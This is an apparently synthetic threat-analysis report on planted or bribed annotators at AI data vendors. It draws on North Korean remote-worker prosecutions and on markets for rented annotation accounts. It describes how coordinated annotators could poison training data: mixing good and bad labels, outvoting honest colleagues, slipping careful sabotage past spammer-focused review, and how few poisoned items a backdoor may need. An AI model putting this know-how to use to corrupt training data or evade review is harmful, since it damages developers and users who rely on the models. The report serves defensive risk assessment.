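# Malicious workers on data-annotation platforms: how they could get in and how much of one client's data they could reach

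## Who produces human training data and how a hostile worker could get in

Human training data are the answers, ratings and corrections that people write to train or test an AI model. A model trained on much of the public internet still has to learn what a good answer looks like, so developers pay people to show it. Developers rarely employ these people themselves. The developer, or client, buys the data from a vendor, a company that recruits remote workers, assigns them tasks and delivers the results. The workers are usually called annotators, a term that covers both someone who tags video clips at home and a lawyer who drafts contracts for a chatbot to imitate.

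Vendors hire annotators remotely, quickly and in large numbers. This raises a security concern, because a foreign intelligence service or a rival company might place its own people among them, or pay existing annotators, to corrupt the data deliberately. Either kind of worker is a planted annotator. How much damage planted annotators could do depends on whether vendors would hire them and how much of one client's work they would receive.

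### One task, from client to annotator and back

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) is the fullest public account of how an annotation job runs. The feature, written for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. A job starts when a client discovers that its model is weak at something, say chemistry, and asks a vendor for chemists. The vendor finds them and sets a target time per task. Each chemist works through tasks one at a time, and other workers review the finished items. Once there are enough items, the vendor delivers a batch, and the job stops while the client checks how the data affect the model. The client may then order more, narrow the order to organic chemists, or switch vendors.

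The reviewers are often contractors themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media), described projects for OpenAI in which some contractors check the work of others. Such projects can include more than ten thousand people. Because these reviewers come from the same workforce they check, a hostile worker could in principle become a reviewer.

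Much of the annotation work for chatbots consists of writing demonstrations, preference labels and grading rubrics. A demonstration is an example answer for the AI to imitate. For the request "explain to a tenant what a break clause is", the annotator writes the explanation a good assistant would give. Some annotators also write the reasoning that leads to the answer, as if it were the chatbot's own thinking.

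A preference label is a judgment of which of two AI answers is better. For example, if a user wants a vegetarian dinner and answer A is lentil soup while answer B is a soup made with chicken stock, the annotator picks A. In real projects, annotators often do more than pick an answer. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, found that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT users' requests, summarise what each user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of answers.

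A grading rubric is a checklist for marking answers to a particular request. For a memo on whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the rubric might give two points for stating the legal deadline and take one away for citing a case that does not exist.

A hostile annotator's power would depend on the type of data they produce. Someone who writes a demonstration chooses every word that the model will imitate, while someone who labels preferences only chooses between texts that the model produced. A bad rubric can lead to wrong grades for every answer later scored with it.

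### Crowdwork platforms and expert-data platforms

Crowdwork platforms offer short tasks to a large open pool of workers. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on its crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk (Silva, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*). The pay can be very low. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) draws on research from 2023 and 2024 to describe Brazilian annotators who classified posts for Meta through the vendor Appen. They earned about ten cents a post and had to classify forty an hour. These sites rely heavily on controls after sign-up, paying workers only if the client accepts their work.

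Expert-data platforms recruit by profession or degree. Mercor, one of the largest, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its competitor Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, summarising a Bloomberg report, gives rates of $20 to $185 an hour for contract work at Mercor and up to $1,000 at Surge AI, another vendor. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates "reaching $150 an hour and beyond". Tasks take hours. One retail specialist interviewed by Dzieza had eight hours for each task, until the vendor cut the target to five and then to three and a half. Sign-up is also more demanding. Mercor has an AI interview applicants on camera, and those it hires must pass a background check and install software that monitors their computer.

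The two kinds of platform overlap in practice. Silva lists both Mercor and Scale AI as crowdwork platforms, which is fair for some of their projects. Mercor had roughly 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, closed the project in November 2025, and invited them to do the same job for $16. The new rate is close to the median of $15 an hour in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the Communications Workers of America, a union. An adversary who wanted to write long demonstrations in law or biology would therefore have to get onto the right project as well as into an "expert" vendor.

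Large clients also spread their orders across many vendors. Silva, writing in 2026 for SOMO, a Dutch centre that researches multinational companies, counted at least 30 vendors that supply one or more of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. These are minimum figures because they are based on public information, and Amazon, Google and Meta declined in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they use. The figures also cover every kind of data work, much of which may have nothing to do with a flagship chatbot.

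A client with 15 or 18 vendors has 15 or 18 hiring processes that an adversary could get through. But someone who gets into one vendor can reach only the work the client buys there, and the vendor has other customers too. Mercor, for example, works with all of the top five AI labs, according to a podcast introduction in Lenny's Newsletter. Some vendors are much less diversified. Silva reports single clients that account for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, and an adversary might therefore choose a vendor where the target is nearly half the business. The adversary would lose that access if the client left. Google dropped Appen in 2024, when it accounted for about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, and announced a break with Scale AI in 2025 after Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of that company.

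### Katya's client

Katya, a pseudonymous worker in Dzieza's feature, applied to Mercor after her career in content marketing had faltered. She passed the AI interview and joined a project where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Nobody told her the project's purpose or whose model it was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". Two days later Mercor paused the project, and a few days after that cancelled it. Her next offer, to evaluate conversations between chatbots and users, arrived on a Sunday evening with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. She has applied for dozens of jobs at the company and got three.

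A planted annotator in Katya's position could not have chosen which client's data to work on, and might never have learned whether she had reached the client she was after. Katya's experience is common. Dias found that listings very often give a nickname instead of the client's name, and that workers must often sign a confidentiality agreement when they accept a task. Under such agreements, annotators who learn who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

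Workers can sometimes tell who the client is despite the secrecy. The people who tagged Instagram videos knew that the job was for Meta, and the contractors on Project Lily saw ChatGPT conversations. The secrecy mostly hampers an adversary who is targeting one particular developer, because one who would be content to damage any leading American model does not need to know the client's name.

### Four routes in

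The hidden worker applies under a false identity, which may be stolen, borrowed or invented, and the vendor's identity check fails to catch it at sign-up.

A worker can get around the identity check by renting an account. A real person passes the check and then lets someone else work under the account, usually for a share of the pay. There is a market in such accounts. A facilitator is anyone who lends a hidden worker an account, a name, a face or an address.

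An adversary can bribe a genuine worker to give particular answers. An identity check won't detect this, because the worker is who they claim to be. Low and irregular pay makes workers easier to bribe. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, the median wage and hours came to $22,620 a year, 86 per cent of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. An identity check would also miss a sympathiser who signs up under their own name and takes instructions from outside.

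An applicant may use a real name but invent credentials, such as a doctorate or ten years in banking, to get into projects that would otherwise be closed to them. An adversary can combine false credentials with any of the other routes, for instance by renting the account of someone whose profile already lists a medical degree.

### Who breaks the rules for money

Most of the rule-breaking that vendors deal with is not sabotage. Spammers submit careless or machine-made work because it pays the same and takes less time. One contractor told Cox that people on OpenAI projects use AI "all the time" and that it is the quickest way to lose the job. Another, who had lost the job over it, said they needed "a little boost". Mercor says that its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches. The retail specialist whose target time kept shrinking turned off the monitoring software and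 asked chatbots for help, and the annotators in Brazil used ChatGPT under similar pressure.

Someone who works under a rented account usually wants to earn money too, but has more reason than the spammer to do decent work, because poor ratings would end the income. Both deceive the vendor, but neither gains anything if the model gets worse.

A spammer's errors are scattered, and clients can reduce them through redundancy, by giving the same item to several annotators and combining their answers. Planted annotators would want their errors to push the data in the same direction, and several of them assigned to the same item could outvote an honest colleague. Shay Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS (2026), warns that malicious annotators are particularly hard to detect when they mix accurate labels with bad ones.

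The same primer cites research on Mechanical Turk in which 25 to 35 per cent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, and reasons from there that 3 to 5 per cent of annotators, acting together, could significantly alter a model's behaviour. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the Mechanical Turk figure is evidence of how much careless work gets through, while the effect of a small coordinated group depends on how the client assigns items and combines labels. Similarly, the presence of many impostors and spammers at a vendor is good evidence that a saboteur could get in, but poor evidence that one has.

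### What an attack would need

A planted annotator can corrupt one client's model only if they get onto the platform, receive that client's tasks and get bad work past review.

Getting in looks like the easiest step, at least for ordinary projects. According to Dzieza, vendors recruit constantly, Mercor pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars, and vendors have no reason to limit the number of applicants because interviews are automated. Overhiring costs the vendor nothing, since contractors without tasks aren't paid.

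That surplus of workers makes the second condition harder to meet. Task routing, the rules and decisions that determine who receives which client's tasks, starts from an eligible pool of workers whose skills, language, country and ratings qualify them for the project. Being in the pool does not guarantee work. Annotators on Katya's second project dropped whatever they were doing when a batch appeared and raced to finish tasks before the supply ran out. Two-thirds of the respondents to the Communications Workers of America survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes a Venezuelan annotator who logs in at four in the morning because a 15-minute delay can leave her with nothing. Mushro surveyed only 30 people and is affiliated with an annotation company, Sapien AI,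 but this account agrees with the other two.

Some systems give workers a little choice over their tasks. Contractors on Project Lily pick tasks from a dashboard, but Cox reports that they see the user's prompt only after clicking. INSS highlights strategic selection of items as a tactic of malicious annotators. This tactic would be more useful on a site that showed the topic before workers chose a task.

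Review is the hardest condition to judge from outside. The instructions for the OpenAI projects describe AI detectors as unreliable and forbid reviewers to use them, or to tell a suspected colleague what raised the suspicion. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspicious speed, which are signs of a spammer. A patient saboteur who writes carefully would show none of them. The client's own test of each batch might not help much either, because a few bad items need not lower the average. However, a planted annotator needs good ratings to keep receiving tasks, so most of their work would improve the model.

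The number of bad items an attacker would need is uncertain. INSS cites an experiment by Anthropic and others in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model with 13 billion parameters. The main result concerned documents in the bulk text from which a model first learns, so the number can't be assumed to hold for demonstrations, let alone preference labels, but it is a useful yardstick. An annotator who spends four hours on each demonstration and works forty hours a week writes ten a week, so 250 would take one person about six months if every one were corrupt and tasks never ran out. Several people could do it faster, but the attacker would have to get them all in.

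### The public record on deliberate corruption

A limited search of press coverage and research up to December 2026 found no public case of an adversary placing or paying an annotator to corrupt a developer's data. It did find one annotator who admitted to sabotage on their own initiative. This contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and sometimes chose at random. The contractor was less sure that this had an effect, since hundreds of other people rate the same kind of output, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", as quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

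The admission is anonymous, names no client and comes with no evidence that any model changed. No one has reported that an outside party was involved. If the admission is true, a person with hostile intent held such a job and was paid for bad preference labels, at least for a while.

Deliberate poisoning has also appeared outside annotation. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign to damage AI models by asking website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. The campaign's members chose a method that doesn't require getting hired. A source told The Register, which broke the story, that they work for major American AI companies.

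The INSS primer's section on crowdsourced labelling likewise relies on experiments and general research and names no incident. This is some evidence that such incidents are rare, since the press does report other kinds of misconduct at vendors. It is not strong evidence, because workers are bound by confidentiality agreements, vendors could lose customers if an incident became public, and a careful planted annotator's output would look much like ordinary hurried mistakes.

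## North Korea's remote worker scheme

The evidence is much fuller for other kinds of remote work, where North Korea has placed thousands of people under false names. Investigators call them IT workers because most are programmers, and their wages help pay for the country's nuclear and missile programmes. American prosecutors have taken several of the rings involved to court, and the court papers describe in detail how North Korea gets its workers through remote hiring.

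### The people behind one false employee

The worker does the actual job, from North Korea or from abroad, often from Dandong or Shenyang, Chinese cities near the border. Workers belong to teams and keep little of what they earn. In its notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026), the FBI estimates that the state takes 85 to 90 per cent of the revenue. Most workers also have to record their screens to account for each day's work, so a copy of whatever the employer shows them routinely leaves the company.

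The workers use other people's identities. Some teams steal an American's details and forge documents that combine that person's name with the worker's photograph. Others use the identity of someone who agrees to lend it. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which eleven governments issued together, describes people in third countries who supply images of their own identity documents so that a North Korean can register on an online work platform. KnowBe4's *Amazon Warns of Fraudulent North Korean Job Applicants* (2025) reports that Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, has seen networks of people who hand over their LinkedIn accounts for payment. Middlemen also supply identities. The Justice Department has announced guilty pleas from one such broker, a Ukrainian, and four Americans.

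If the employer wants to see the applicant, a stand-in can attend the interview. Some stand-ins meet the employer in person to win its trust.

Once hired, the worker needs to appear to be in the right country. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a facilitator keeps it switched on and connected while the worker controls it from abroad. A home with several of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The employer pays the wages into an account that a facilitator or an associate controls, and the money moves on to China or elsewhere. Sometimes the account belongs to an outsider who takes a fee from each payment.

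One facilitator can do several of these jobs. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, received the computers, installed the remote-access software and filled out identity forms. She charged the workers $176,850, Fortune (2025) reported. Another facilitator, a Nashville man named Knoot, charged much less. He hosted laptops from about July 2022 to August 2023 for $15,100, according to the Justice Department.

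### The Kejia Wang case

Kejia Wang, an American citizen in New Jersey, managed the American side of a ring that operated from about 2021 until October 2024. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* contains the charges to which he pleaded guilty, and a companion indictment of his associates (Justice Department, 2025) gives further details.

In 2021 a manager of an IT company based in North Korea told Wang to set up an American company through which the manager's employees could get work. Wang registered one at his home address and later added a second. Neither had any real business. In 2023 he travelled twice to China to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean.

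Members of the ring opened an account with a commercial background-check service and used it to confirm the names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers of more than 700 Americans. They used at least 39 of those identities in job applications. An employer who ran a check on one of them would have seen a real person's history.

A software firm in California hired one of the workers in January 2023. He had sent copies of a forged Californian driving licence and a forged Social Security card, and signed the federal form on which new employees declare that they may work in the United States. He said he lived in California, but at his request the firm sent his laptop to Kejia Wang's house in New Jersey, which he gave as his own address. His wages went through an American bank to a money-transfer account in the name of someone living in Taiwan. The arrangement lasted almost sixteen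 months.

The court papers follow the ring's workers at four companies:

| Employer | On the payroll | Wages paid | Employer's clean-up and legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm, California | January 2023 to May 2024 | $198,850 | $282,298 |
| Semiconductor distributor, Massachusetts | January to November 2023 | $117,643 | no figure |
| Defence contractor, California (three workers) | January to April 2024 | $77,073 | $106,200 |
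| Online media company, Massachusetts | April to September 2022 | $58,168 | $63,750 |

The indictment gives a lower wage figure for the media company, $31,365. The higher figure fits better with what the other employers paid, which works out to roughly $140,000 to $155,000 a year per worker.

The defence contractor, which develops AI-powered equipment, hired three of the ring's workers in just over six weeks. Ten days after the first one started, someone overseas began downloading technical files from the company's servers, including files marked as subject to American export controls on military technology. The downloads continued until 2 April 2024. The company fired one of the three the next day and had stopped paying all three by 4 April, so it probably discovered them at the same time.

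A stolen identity could remain in use after the worker using it lost a job. The worker at the semiconductor distributor received his last wages in late November 2023, and two weeks later someone applied to the defence contractor under the same stolen name and got the job. A year after the media company dismissed "Wandee C.", another employer was paying wages in that name. An employee of a payment company wrote to Kejia Wang to ask about the deposit. Wang replied that Wandee C. was an engineer whom his company had hired and then outsourced. The account kept receiving money from American employers for almost eleven more months.

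The whole ring used the identities of more than 80 Americans, got jobs at more than 100 companies and brought in at least $5 million. It cost the employers at least another $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. The facilitators received about $696,000, or 14 per cent of the revenue, which is less than $7,000 for each company they helped to deceive. Kejia Wang paid two of his laptop hosts $18,715 and $36,457 over about a year. Another host was an active-duty member of the American military with a security clearance.

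A federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang, who hosted many of the laptops, to 92 months. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, published in April 2026, reports that eight other defendants remain at large.

### How large the scheme is

Estimates of the scheme's revenue differ by a factor of about three. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives the highest figure, nearly $800 million in 2024. A 2022 U.S. government advisory estimated hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and up to $300,000 for a single worker. The United Nations has estimated $250 million to $600 million a year, though this report takes that figure from My Privacy Blog, which took it from Fortune.

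The largest estimate, $800 million a year, is hard to reconcile with the court cases. The Wang ring earned at least $5 million in a little under four years, or about $1.3 million a year. It would take about 600 rings of that size to reach the estimate, whereas the FBI writes of dozens of teams that hire facilitators. Prosecutors may have found only a small part of the scheme, and the workers also earn money outside the United States and by trading currencies, but the estimate could also be too high. Still, $800 million equals the pay from about 5,300 full-time jobs at the wages the Wang ring's employers paid. A workforce in the thousands could conceivably hold that many, since its members often hold more than one job.

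Amazon says it stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining the company between April 2024 and December 2025 and found one who got through, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800*. A year later the total was close to 3,900, as DiMolfetta reported in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 90 in the first period to about 175 in the following year. Some of the rise may come from better detection, and the total excludes applicants Amazon failed to notice. It also covers only jobs at the company, not workers on Mechanical Turk.

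Security vendors, which have a commercial interest in the problem, publish more dramatic numbers. Endorsed, a startup that screens job applicants, estimates that 47 per cent of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States now show patterns associated with the scheme, up from 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) lists some traits of the flagged applications. They often claim a home in Texas, a degree from a Texan university and a past job at Amazon or Google, and the most common first names include Sai and Michael. Many honest programmers fit that description, and Endorsed's chief executive concedes that no single trait should make anyone a suspect. The 47 per cent therefore measures how many applications Endorsed's system flags, and the share that North Koreans send could be far lower.

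Material Security, another security company, has more useful figures because it followed individual applicants through the hiring process. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 2,429 suspected false personas contacted the organisations Material Security monitors in one year. Of these, 1,100 got as far as an interview and 27 (one in 90 of all the personas) reached onboarding, the stage of offer letters, background checks and equipment requests. Forty-one per cent of the personas appeared at more than one organisation, and one appeared at 19.

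A success rate of one in 90 could still produce several placements, because applying takes little effort. Ten placements at that rate would take 900 applications, and Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, linked a single cluster of North Korean operators to applications at more than 1,100 companies over a few months. The true rate could be higher or lower. Material can count only the personas it suspects, so it misses the most convincing ones, and some of its suspects may be real people looking for work.

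### A warning addressed to work platforms

On 31 July 2026 the United States and ten allies warned companies against employing North Korean IT workers. The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* (2026) lists the allies as Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. According to Pindrop, the FBI said in a statement released with the alert that eight people had gone to prison in 2026 for their part in such schemes. North Korea accused the eleven governments of trying to "tarnish the image" of the country, according to The Star's *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026).

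The alert applies more directly to annotation vendors than the Wang case does, because part of it is written for companies that run online platforms for contract work. It lists signs for them to look for: several accounts that share one identity document, account holders whose names don't match the payment account, and accounts with implausibly long working hours. It also notes that several people may take turns using one account. An annotation vendor could see all of these signs in a rented account, no matter who was renting it.

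But the alert, issued by the governments that have studied the scheme most closely, does not mention data annotation or name AI training data as a target. It describes workers building websites, mobile applications, other software and blockchain products.

### More paid helpers and a wider range of jobs

Employers and police have become better at spotting these workers, and the teams have responded by hiring more people. According to the FBI's October notice, they now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings, confirm false identities and lend out social media accounts with years of genuine history. Some Americans have taken urine tests or given fingerprints in a worker's place. A check that requires a live person can therefore fail if the team pays someone to stand in for the worker.

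The teams look for people who are short of money. They advertise on ordinary job boards, often for freelance work with simple duties such as hosting a laptop, and pose as Chinese nationals or Ukrainian refugees. Annotators would be likely recruits because many have money worries and already have the accounts that an outsider would want to borrow.

Some teams have also begun to subcontract the work. After getting a job, they hire a freelancer in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a nearby country to do it for a fraction of the salary. An employer that believes it has hired an American may therefore have hired a North Korean who has a Nigerian write the code. This suits someone who wants to collect several salaries at once, but it would suit a saboteur less well, since every freelancer would either have to know about the plan or produce honest work.

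Police raids give some support to the FBI's observation that the teams now prefer more laptop farms with fewer computers in each. In October 2024, agents searched eight locations linked to the Wang ring and recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices, or about nine per address. Nationwide actions that the Justice Department announced in June 2025 seized about 200 computers, and police raided nearly 30 farms that year, or about seven computers per farm. In September 2026, agents seized 187 devices from more than 40 homes in Texas, or fewer than five per home. The counts are not strictly comparable because some include equipment other than laptops.

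*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) describes those raids and an indictment that the Justice Department announced with them. Prosecutors accuse two Americans, Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, of helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. Greig also reports that facilitators have made threats in person against companies that removed North Korean accounts, a risk that a platform with thousands of accounts might not expect.

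The jobs are no longer all in IT. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes three investigations by Huntress, a security company. In February 2026, Huntress flagged three employees of an Australian healthcare company as North Koreans posing as Chinese. Two of their passports looked suspiciously alike, and the household bills they submitted as proof of address contained odd wording. In August, investigators at a financial services firm found remote-control hardware attached to an employee's computer.

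The third case, also from August, involved a sales and marketing hire who had started 13 days earlier. He appeared to be using a real man's identity, with his own face in place of the man's. Police had published the man's name, date of birth and photograph after an arrest, so a web search for the name could have exposed the hire before he started.

These three cases come from one vendor, and the workers are suspects whom no court has judged. But the cases weaken the argument that annotation is safe because the scheme is confined to programming jobs. A team that can pass someone off as a marketing specialist could probably also pass someone off as a copywriter who rates chatbot answers.

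### Wages, theft and sabotage

Most of these workers seem to want to keep their jobs. Schmidt described their aim as "get hired, get paid, and funnel wages back" to the weapons programmes, in a post quoted in The Daily Beast's *Amazon Inundated With Job Applications From Suspected North Korean Agents*. Huntress observed that they often do the work they were hired for. The Californian software firm is unlikely to have paid its fake engineer for almost sixteen months if the code had been useless.

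The FBI has found that some workers also steal data, or threaten to leak it unless the company pays, but their motive still appears to be money. Money is a weaker explanation for the theft of the defence contractor's files, because military technology is valuable to North Korea whether or not anyone pays for it, and the indictment alleges that the ring specifically sought jobs at contractors with security clearance. Whether the theft was ordered from above or was one worker's initiative, someone whose job was to earn wages also served another of the state's interests.

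That is the best evidence in the scheme for expecting sabotage, but it is indirect. In none of the cases above did a worker deliberately do the job badly to harm the employer's product. The North Korean government receives up to 90 per cent of a worker's pay, so it has a good reason to want the work done well, since bad work puts that income at risk. It would also gain little from making an American chatbot worse, unless another government paid for it.

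However, a state that already has thousands of false workers in place can redirect a few of them without new recruitment and lose only their salaries. The existing scheme would also be excellent cover, because an employer who discovered a false identity would assume the usual financial motive. Employers tend to find these workers through odd documents, addresses and devices, so errors that looked like incompetence could go unnoticed even in a company that later dismissed the person who made them.

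Both arguments seem partly right. The scheme is strong evidence that a state can get large numbers of workers hired under false identities and keep them in place for years. But because the scheme exists to earn wages, it offers little evidence about whether any state would use such workers to corrupt data.

How far this example applies to other governments is also uncertain. The FBI considers North Korea the only country that has devoted national resources to employment fraud on this scale. Another adversary would have to start with a smaller operation, but planting a few dozen annotators would not require a national programme. It could also hire much of the help it needed, since the identity brokers, account lenders and laptop hosts work for pay and often don't know who is paying them.

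### A software job and annotation work compared

The prosecuted cases involve salaried programmers. Annotation work is different, which makes some steps of the scheme easier for an adversary and others harder.

| | Salaried software job | Piecework annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $140,000 to $155,000 a year in the Wang case | Median of $22,620 a year among American data workers; far higher hourly rates for some experts |
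| Vetting | Identity documents, right-to-work form, usually interviews | Light on many crowdwork sites; automated video interview and background check at Mercor |
| Access | Source code, internal files, company network | The tasks the worker receives |
| Choice of target | The applicant chooses the employer | The vendor assigns the work, often without naming the client |
| Time in place | Six weeks to sixteen months in the Wang case | Projects can end within days; no public figures for false annotators |

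Annotation is probably absent from the official warnings because it pays less than programming. A team that can get a programmer's salary would give up most of its income by labelling images. Expert projects are more tempting, and there have been suspected North Korean workers at Mercor. At $75 an hour, a full working year would match what the Wang ring's programmers earned, though few annotators get steady hours.

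Low pay keeps out North Korean workers who are after wages, but it offers much less protection against an adversary who wants to damage the model. The Nashville host's fee of $15,100 for about a year is two-thirds of the median data worker's annual wage, so a team living on crowdwork earnings could hardly afford him unless several workers shared the cost. An intelligence service could pay him even if it lost money on every placement. It might not need him, since annotators commonly work on their own computers and there is no company laptop to host.

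The software employers in the Wang case vetted applicants more thoroughly than many crowdwork sites do, yet they accepted forged documents. A software company also usually fills one post at a time, with a manager who works with the new hire every day. An annotation vendor may take on hundreds of people for a project after automated interviews, and its staff may never speak to them afterwards. Material's figure of one success in 90 could easily be too low for such a vendor, though nobody has published a comparable count.

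The access that comes with a salaried job is much more dangerous than an annotator's. The false engineer at the defence contractor got into its servers within ten days. A programmer at an AI developer might be able to reach training code or whole datasets, whereas an annotator can change only the items that arrive in the queue. An adversary who could get either job would generally prefer the programming job. Annotation becomes attractive when the adversary wants to influence the model without the risk of entering the company's network, or when the developer screens its own staff much more carefully than its vendors screen theirs, which is plausible for a leading AI company.

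Workers in the Wang case lasted between six weeks and sixteen months. At ten demonstrations a week, an annotator with steady work could write about 60 in the shorter period and more than 650 in the longer. In practice, a planted annotator might stay with a vendor for a year but spend only a few weeks on the target client's data.

Dismissal, however, may be less of a setback in annotation than in a salaried job. The Wang ring reused a stolen name two weeks after the previous employer last paid it, and the next company knew nothing about it. Unless the many annotation vendors share information about the accounts they close, an annotator removed by one can apply to another under the same name.

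## The trade in annotation accounts

People buy, sell and rent annotation accounts openly on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. Most customers seem to want the wages, as do the North Korean teams that borrow Americans' accounts. But sellers have little reason to ask whether a customer wants to earn money or corrupt a client's data.

The most detailed report on the trade is *Scams and Shadow Workers* by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates how automated systems affect society. Two of its reporting fellows, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, used false names and posed first as a man in Spain who could lend his identity or buy an account, and then as an account owner looking for someone to do the work. They focused on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, because traders mentioned it most often.

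### Why an account is worth money

Outlier pays different rates in different countries. Scale AI told AFP (2025) that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Minimum wages vary greatly between countries.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes two workers whose pay illustrates the gap. John, who lived in Brighton and was about to start a doctorate in literature, earned $15 an hour for questioning chatbots and judging their answers. A worker in India earned $20 to $30 for about 15 hours of comparing pairs of chatbot answers, or between $1.33 and $2 an hour, but Outlier then suspended the account and paid none of it. John's hourly rate was roughly 8 to 11 times the Indian worker's, though this is only a rough guide because their tasks may have differed in difficulty.

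If the Indian worker did John's job on John's account and they split the money equally, each would get $7.50 an hour. The worker would earn about four to six times the Indian rate, and John would be paid only for the use of his name. Scale AI would pay a British rate for labour it could have bought for much less in India, and a client that had ordered British writers would not get them.

Without this trade, many Kenyans would have no account at all. Scale AI's older platform, Remotasks, had a large workforce in Kenya until March 2024, when it abruptly shut down there and locked everyone out of their accounts, CBS News reported. The closure left many experienced annotators with no legitimate way to keep working for Scale AI.

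Vendors' efforts to stop fraud may also make accounts more valuable. According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which quotes a Business Insider investigation, Scale AI has barred users in some countries from certain projects to curb cheating. Such a ban excludes honest workers as well as dishonest ones, and gives those who still want the work a stronger reason to rent an account from a country that Scale AI accepts.

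Account renting is older than chatbot training. Families have long shared single accounts on online work sites, and in parts of South America people have used valuable accounts to pay off debts. Couriers and drivers rent accounts too. Fortune (2025) found an Uber Eats account on offer for as little as $65, and Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes a Facebook group for renting Uber accounts that had 2,600 members. Many people who rent courier accounts are migrants without permission to work, according to a specialist whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, and some owners lend them accounts for free. Couriers have to be in the city where they deliver, but annotators can work from another continent, so the owner of a Canadian or Italian annotation account has far more potential renters.

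### Bartolome, who could lend an identity or buy an account

The reporters began with a Facebook post that promised more than $1,000 a week for training AI models from home. The post linked to a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, run by someone with a Kenyan phone number who claimed to hold verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The reporters joined as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number and Spanish identity papers.

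A man who called himself Felix soon got in touch. He wanted to open an Outlier account in the name of someone in Spain, to use himself or possibly to sell. Felix asked for Bartolome's personal details and started the registration. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photograph of an identity document.

They were right to stop, but as a result we don't know whether Felix would have got the account. The experiment does show that, within one conversation, he was ready to use a stranger's identity. In this report's terms, Bartolome would have been a facilitator, and the documents he lent would have been genuine.

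Felix also said that he got ten false accounts a day ready for work, which would be 3,650 a year. Outlier's general manager has said that tens of thousands of people earned money on the platform in a year, so Felix alone would have supplied the equivalent of roughly 4 to 18 per cent of its paid workforce. Either he was exaggerating, which is likely in a sales pitch, or most of his accounts were closed or idle soon after he opened them.

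Bartolome then tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan offered a European account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. After Bartolome paid, Rehan asked for another $30 for software that the buyer would supposedly need. Bartolome paid that too, and Rehan asked for $50 more. When Bartolome objected, Rehan complained of rudeness and kept asking for the money. The reporters gave up after paying $100 and never received an account.

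The low price should have been a warning, because at $35 an hour a buyer would have earned it back in two hours. An owner who had such an account would make more by keeping it and taking half of the earnings for months. A low price for outright sale therefore suggests that the account does not exist, that it has no work, or that the seller expects the platform to close it soon.

Another member of the group, who noticed that Bartolome had a Spanish number and identity papers, invited him to join in credit-card fraud against a Spanish hypermarket chain. AlgorithmWatch says that criminal networks are taking over the management of work accounts. The experiment is evidence that some people in the trade commit other crimes, but one invitation and one dishonest seller don't show that organised groups control the market.

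### Tudor, who had an account and wanted workers

For the second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who wanted someone else to do his Outlier work. They advertised in a Facebook group and offered 40 per cent of the account's earnings to whoever did the tasks.

Seven people replied. Sanjib, from India, didn't want the work and instead offered access to an Indian Outlier account for $25. The price is consistent with the low demand for Indian accounts, which few buyers want because the pay is so low. The other six were Kenyans, and all said they could get around the platform's location restrictions.

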